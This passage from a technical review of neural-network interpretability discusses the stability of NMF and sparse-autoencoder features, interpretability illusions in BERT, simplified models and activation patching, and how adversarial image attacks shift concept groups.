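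The semi-NMF result also conflicts with *DUNE*, which classed the method as unstable. An analyst can't rely on either result and has to measure stability for the network, data and $k$ being used.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP layer of the language model Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. They counted a feature as shared if the direction that detects it and the direction that writes it to the output both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of the features were shared. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

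Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its closest match in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. An analyst with one SAE would therefore miss features that another run could find.

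Larger dictionaries shared fewer features, and longer training increased the overlap. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had found training robust to two different seeds, but Paulo and Belrose point out that such earlier results came from smaller SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, a design that also gave more overlap in their own experiments. They conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

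Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the instability is less damaging than these percentages imply. In their experiments, the stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare patterns in the surface form of the text. They were not pure noise, though, because together they covered a similar space from run to run. Similarly, every exact factorization of the two-row table uses the same plane, and only the directions chosen within it differ.

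### Different data and layers

Changing the inputs can matter as much as changing the seed. Removing the positions that show only an animal or only a car gave a table that had one solution infinitely many. On real activations, Fel and colleagues changed as little as 5 or 10% of the data instead of the seed and saw a similar pattern of instability. Testing on altered data is especially important for methods with fixed starting values. NMF started from an SVD is deterministic, so getting identical groups from repeated runs on the same data isn't evidence that the groups are stable.

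Stability also varies with depth. Paulo and Belrose found similar overlap throughout the middle layers, with less in the early layers and the last one. Groups from two different layers are harder to compare because the layers have different neurons, so the weights can't be matched. If the rows for both layers correspond to the same positions or tokens, an analyst can correlate the groups' coefficients instead. A high correlation means that two groups occur in the same places, but they might still detect different things, such as a wheel and a whole car.

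### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to repeat the factorization and match the groups across runs. Mahner and colleagues ran their method 30 times per dataset and kept the run most similar to the others. They didn't average the runs because an average of good solutions may not be a solution. To keep chance matches from inflating the score, they paired dimensions using half of the inputs and measured agreement on the other half. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for brain scans, 0.94 for CLIP and above 0.99 for three small sets of human judgments.

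Repeating the runs multiplies the computing time, and keeping only the features that recur discards readable ones like the feature for court citations. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the distinct features from several SAEs, which gave more stable SAEs that explained as much variance as before.

Another remedy is to build each group by combining real activations, as convex NMF does. An archetypal SAE uses the same formula, $W = CA$ with $C \ge 0$, but also requires each row of $C$ to sum to 1, so every group is a weighted average of those activations.

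DINOv2 produces over 250 million rows for the ImageNet photographs, far too many to give each one a weight. Fel and colleagues therefore use k-means to replace the rows with 32,000 cluster centres. The relaxed version also lets each group move a short distance away from the average. In the table, this version is about as stable as convex NMF and reconstructs the activations almost as well as a TopK SAE.

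Some of that stability comes from how the method chooses its starting groups. In the published pseudocode, every run starts with the first $k$ cluster centres as its groups. If the runs share the same centres, the seed doesn't affect where the groups begin. The method also adds choices for the analyst, including the number of centres and how far the groups may move.

A stable method does not necessarily find the right groups. Fel and colleagues tested this on collages of four objects drawn from a known set of 9 to 20. They gave each method as many groups as there were objects in the set, then measured how accurately the best group for each object detected whether it was present. On DINOv2 activations, archetypal SAEs averaged 95%, semi-NMF 83%, TopK SAEs 81% and convex NMF 76%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set. Convex NMF was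 the most stable method in the earlier comparison, but here it was probably not much better than this baseline.

Using more data can help too, but standard NMF programs load the whole table at once, and the DINOv2 activations, at 768 numbers per row, would take up about 770 gigabytes. Online algorithms read the table in batches. The update for $W$ needs only $U^\top U$ and $U^\top A$, whose sizes depend on the number of groups and neurons, not the number of rows. A program can therefore compute the coefficients for one batch, add its contribution to these two matrices, update $W$ and delete the batch. However, the contributions from early batches were computed using groups that have since changed. The program can give these contributions less weight, but the final groups then depend on the order in which the data arrive.

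## Whether the groups are units the network uses

Groups that recur in every run may still only summarize a layer's activity. Calling a group a feature the network represents, or a part it computes with, is a stronger claim and needs different evidence.

| Reading | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The group describes the layer's activity on the inputs studied | Low reconstruction error and a label people agree on, for those inputs |
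| Represented feature | The group's direction corresponds to one property of the input | The coefficient follows that property in other datasets too, and when someone changes only that property |
| Working part | Later layers use the group as one unit | Changing the coefficient within its usual range changes the output as predicted, and moving activity between the group's neurons changes little |

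### Firing together and being used together

Suppose a layer has an ear neuron and a fur neuron, and an analyst has only photographs of furry dogs. Both neurons have the same activation in every photograph, so the rows of the activation matrix are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). NMF reproduces them without error from a single group, (1, 1). The next layer, however, uses the two neurons separately:

$$\text{dog} = 2 \times \text{ear}, \qquad \text{cat} = 1 \times \text{fur}$$

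The group passes all the usual tests on these photographs. Its top examples are all furry dogs, and replacing the activations with their reconstruction leaves both scores unchanged. Removing the group lowers the "dog" score to zero, and doubling it doubles the score.

Now suppose the input shows a cat, with activations (0, 3). The original scores are 0 for "dog" and 3 for "cat". The best coefficient for the group is 1.5, so the reconstruction is (1.5, 1.5), which gives scores of 3 for "dog" and 1.5 for "cat". Replacing the activations with the reconstruction therefore changes the classification from "cat" to "dog".

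The analyst could have discovered the problem without the cat example, by moving activity from one neuron to the other. Changing the activations from (2, 2) to (3, 1) leaves the group's coefficient at 2, but increases the lead of "dog" over "cat" from 2 to 5. Moving the same distance along the group, to (3, 3), increases the lead only to 3. If the next layer used the group as a unit, the first change would have had no effect. The weekday experiment in GPT-2 Large came close to such a test. It amplified the shared and exclusive neurons of each group separately, and the two sets had clearly different effects.

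### Readable examples

Analysts usually start by looking at the inputs where a group's coefficient is highest. If these inputs share a property, we can conclude that very high coefficients go with that property in this collection, but we can't yet conclude anything about moderate coefficients or other collections.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a neuron can seem to represent different things depending on the collection of text used to study it. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four sources and recorded the 768 values in its last layer at the marker that opens each sentence. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 was most active on those asking what a song means. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, it was most active on historical events, in sentences that began with a date. In novels,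 it was most active on sentences in which characters took things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. An analyst with only one of these collections would have given the neuron a confident but misleading label.

The researchers then had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of 25 neurons, compared with 14% of 29 sets of random sentences. But they also found one for 82% of 33 random directions. Finding a pattern is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a special role in the network. The same applies to neuron groups, since each group is a direction.

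One reason is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction come from a cluster of similar sentences. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, which explains why a direction's apparent meaning changes from one collection to another. Unusual sentences also contributed. The 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of the top-ten places across all neurons, although the effect persisted without them.

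Top examples can also make a meaningful direction look meaningless. If a direction combines ten properties, its top ten sentences might each illustrate a different property and appear to have nothing in common.

Some directions kept a meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences of each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's value and counted how often 915 common words occurred in each group. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's value for 23 to 30% of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For about 1.6% of pairs, it rose in all four collections or fell in all four, which would almost never happen by chance. This test is stricter than reading top examples because it uses the neuron's whole range. An analyst can run the same test on the coefficients of neuron groups, and can mix random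 directions in with the groups before asking someone to label them.

### Preserved outputs

If a network's output stays the same when $UW$ replaces its activations, the groups together must preserve the information the output depends on, at least for the inputs tested. ICE, CRAFT and FACE all rely on this kind of evidence. It supports the set of groups as a whole, not any one group, because different groups can give the same reconstruction and therefore the same output. Bhusal and colleagues argue that requiring matching predictions helps separate useful groups from spurious ones, but this requirement can do so only when one set of groups leaves out information the prediction depends on.

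A simplified model that preserves the original's outputs on familiar inputs also may not preserve them on new ones, as Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of 20 types of brackets, nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening brackets. The models' accuracy was perfect on familiar arrangements of brackets, nearly perfect on new arrangements and about 75% on deeper nesting.

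An attention layer finds the matching bracket by comparing a "query" vector for the current token with a "key" vector for each earlier token. Friedman and colleagues used 1,000 training sequences to simplify these vectors in the second layer, either by keeping only the leading directions of an SVD or by replacing each vector with the nearest k-means centre. The procedure is the same as in the fidelity tests, where an analyst fits a simpler description to some data and runs the network with it, although here the description is of query and key vectors rather than groups of MLP neurons.

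With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. With eight dimensions, it did poorly on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly. An analyst who studied the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

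The leading directions capture coarse properties, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. These are often enough for familiar sequences, but harder ones require finer distinctions, which account for less of the variance. NMF can also miss these distinctions, because squared error gives little weight to faint patterns. Adding new kinds of input to the data can help, but a feature that the network represents only faintly may still be left out.

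A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When the researchers forced the second layer to put all its attention on the best-matching token, the simplified model behaved like the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

The gap also appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character in Java functions. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java (p ≤ 0.005), but no less often on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the function. Reducing one attention head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. This head appeared to copy earlier text, which requires precise attention, whereas the models could predict spaces and keywords from nearby characters.

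These models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. The gap may be a different size for neuron groups in a large model, but the groups' fidelity on the data used to find them is not enough to predict it.

### Removing a group

If removing a group makes the network worse at something, the network needed part of what was removed. A selective loss is stronger evidence than a general one. For example, removing the buzzsaw group from the CoinRun agent made it run into buzzsaws but hardly affected other failures.

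Even a selective loss doesn't show that the group works as a unit. In the dog example, removing the group lowers the "dog" score through the ear neuron and the "cat" score through the fur neuron, so the group appears to have two effects that actually come from separate neurons. Removing each neuron by itself would show which effect comes from which neuron.

Removal can also miss a group that the network uses, because other neurons may do the same job, like the redundant neurons in Llama that promote words after *an*. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier evidence that some components of language models are normally inactive and take over when another component is removed. The output then changes little, even though the network was using the removed component.

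### Steering and dormant pathways

Successful steering shows that later layers can respond to a direction. It doesn't show that they ever do so on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of three hidden neurons that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; (h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x) \;\rightarrow\; y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

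The third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero. Adding 1 to it raises the output by 2, so a steering experiment would show a strong effect from a neuron the network never uses.

Activation patching seems safer because it copies values from a real input. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, we run the network on input $B$ and change its activations so that they match those of input $A$ in that direction:

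$$h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Patching the dormant neuron by itself does nothing, because it is zero for both inputs. But suppose we patch from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along (0.71, 0.71, 0), a direction that weights the first two neurons equally. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. Only the third neuron carries the signal, and the direction gives it zero weight, even though the result looks like proof that the direction carries the signal. The output changes because the first neuron differs between the inputs, so patching along this direction activates the dormant neuron, which affects the output.

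Makelov and colleagues looked for this problem in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using texts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already found that when the model completes such texts, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send information about the position of the repeated name to heads in later layers, and the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little.

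The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for directions that carry this position information, both in the layer 8 MLP and in the residual stream after that layer. This method trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means the preference is gone on average, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

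| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that three key later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
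| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction seems to carry nearly half of the signal, yet patching the whole MLP, which includes that direction, slightly increased the preference for the right name. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. This kind of false result is easy to get in an MLP. The output weights in GPT-2 Small turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the output.

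The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the direction that most affects the later heads' attention, compared with about 0.03 for typical random directions, and the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it. The researchers could therefore say where the signal comes from, what reads it, and what happens when it changes.

They found a similar problem with factual knowledge in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching a single MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they patched the whole MLP or removed the part of the direction that the output weights ignore. They suggest this explains why researchers can edit a fact in layers where the model doesn't seem to store it.

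NMF and semi-NMF find groups in recorded activity, so the groups are unlikely to be entirely dormant. But a group can combine neurons that respond to a concept with others that produce the steering effect, and steering can push the group's activity far beyond its normal range. The Llama steering results therefore show what the groups can make the model write, which may differ from what they do on ordinary text.

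### The reply

Several of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search dispute this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the word "illusion" and argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later weights ignore, so a direction can be faithful to the network even if those weights ignore part of it.

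They try to show this with the same three-neuron network. The direction (0, 0, 1) contains only the neuron that carries the signal. Its ignored part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), and removing that leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from 5 into 1 with this remainder, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction appears to fail the test.

This result depends on the length of the remainder. The original method patches along directions of length 1, and if we rescale the remainder to that length, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test. This happens because the network has only one output, so once we remove the ignored part, every direction that affects the output becomes the same direction. So this example can't show whether the test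 works in a real model.

Their criticism of the experiments is stronger. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they consider a failure to find anything. They point out that a reduction in preference can look large without any change in behaviour. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components share the signal, so three with an effect this size could together change the answer. The critics also object that the experiment on facts trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may only have learned to produce one answer.

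The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching in the residual stream changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% in the MLP. They too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. The argument about the three-neuron network doesn't affect the comparison with the whole MLP, because that comparison doesn't depend on splitting a direction into parts.

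The reply cites work by Huang and colleagues on GPT-2 XL as another reason not to infer use from activity. They found that neurons whose activity closely follows a concept can have little or no effect on the model's predictions in tasks involving that concept.

### What attacks on images change

Adversarial attacks offer another way to study how groups relate to decisions. An attack makes small changes to an image, often invisible to people, so that a classifier assigns it to a class the attacker has chosen. Mikriukov and colleagues used three such methods against five classifiers, producing 42,000 altered images from photographs in eight ImageNet classes. They also tested visible patches pasted onto the photographs.

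The groups ICE computed from photographs of fire trucks changed after attacks made ResNet18 classify the trucks as taxis. A group for windshields highlighted different areas, and one for the bottom of the cabin fell from first to third in importance. One attack produced a new group that nobody could interpret. After the weakest attack, every group still had a recognizable counterpart, but the groups' importance changed, with a correlation of 0.76 between the old and new values. Some of these changes may not come from the attacks, since groups also vary between sets of ordinary images. Comparing two sets of unaltered photographs would show how much they vary.

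The researchers then subtracted each photograph's original activations from its activations after the attack, set negative differences to zero and used NMF to factorize the resulting changes into three groups. Adding only the part of the change that lay along one group was often enough to raise the probability of the attacker's class and lower that of the true class, though more slowly than adding the full change. Another group usually supported the true class, possibly because the researchers had discarded the negative differences.

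Different attacks aimed at the same class produced some similar groups, even when the original images showed a vehicle, an animal or a fruit. This suggests that the attacks exploit directions tied to the target class. However, three groups leave out much of the change. In ResNet50, it took about 53 PCA directions, or 2.6% of those possible, to account for half the variance in the changes from one of the stronger attacks.

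Adding a group's direction changed the classification, which is causal evidence. But an attack searches for any change that produces the desired output, so it may find directions that the network hardly uses on ordinary photographs, much like the dormant neuron. The groups help explain how someone can fool the classifier, but they may not explain much about how it recognizes a real taxi.

### The case for imperfect groups

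Many of these critics still see value in simplified descriptions. Makelov and colleagues don't conclude that patching is unsuitable for interpretability, and they present the residual-stream direction as an example of using it well. Friedman and colleagues found that a simplified model could explain some of the original model's mistakes on brackets at familiar nesting depths, where both searched for the matching bracket two levels too high or too low. The two models' mistakes differed only at greater depths.

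Wu and colleagues question whether a network must have a single correct set of units. For example, the calculation $x - x + x$ copies $x$, and we can say that either the first or the last term does the copying. If several descriptions are equally valid, asking whether a group predicts the effect of an intervention makes more sense than asking whether it is the network's true unit. Groups that fail on new inputs are still a problem, but the objection that another factorization would have produced different groups is weaker.

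The best practical defence of the groups is that an analyst can test the ideas they suggest without relying on them. CRAFT's groups suggested that a classifier had answered "shovel" because it mistook an astronaut's trousers for ski pants. An analyst could cover the trousers in the photograph and rerun the original classifier. If the answer changed, the trousers mattered, even if the group described the layer poorly. Mikriukov and colleagues propose using changes in groups to detect attacks, which could similarly be tested by measuring detection rates on new attacks.

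Friedman and colleagues compare the situation to research on the retina. Early studies used simple bars and grids. Later studies with natural scenes led to many new discoveries, including cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Experiments with simple patterns could not have revealed what those cells do.

The same limitation makes groups more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. An analyst who finds no suspicious group can't conclude that the network lacks a particular fault, because the relevant feature may be too weak to get its own group or may appear only on inputs that nobody has tried.
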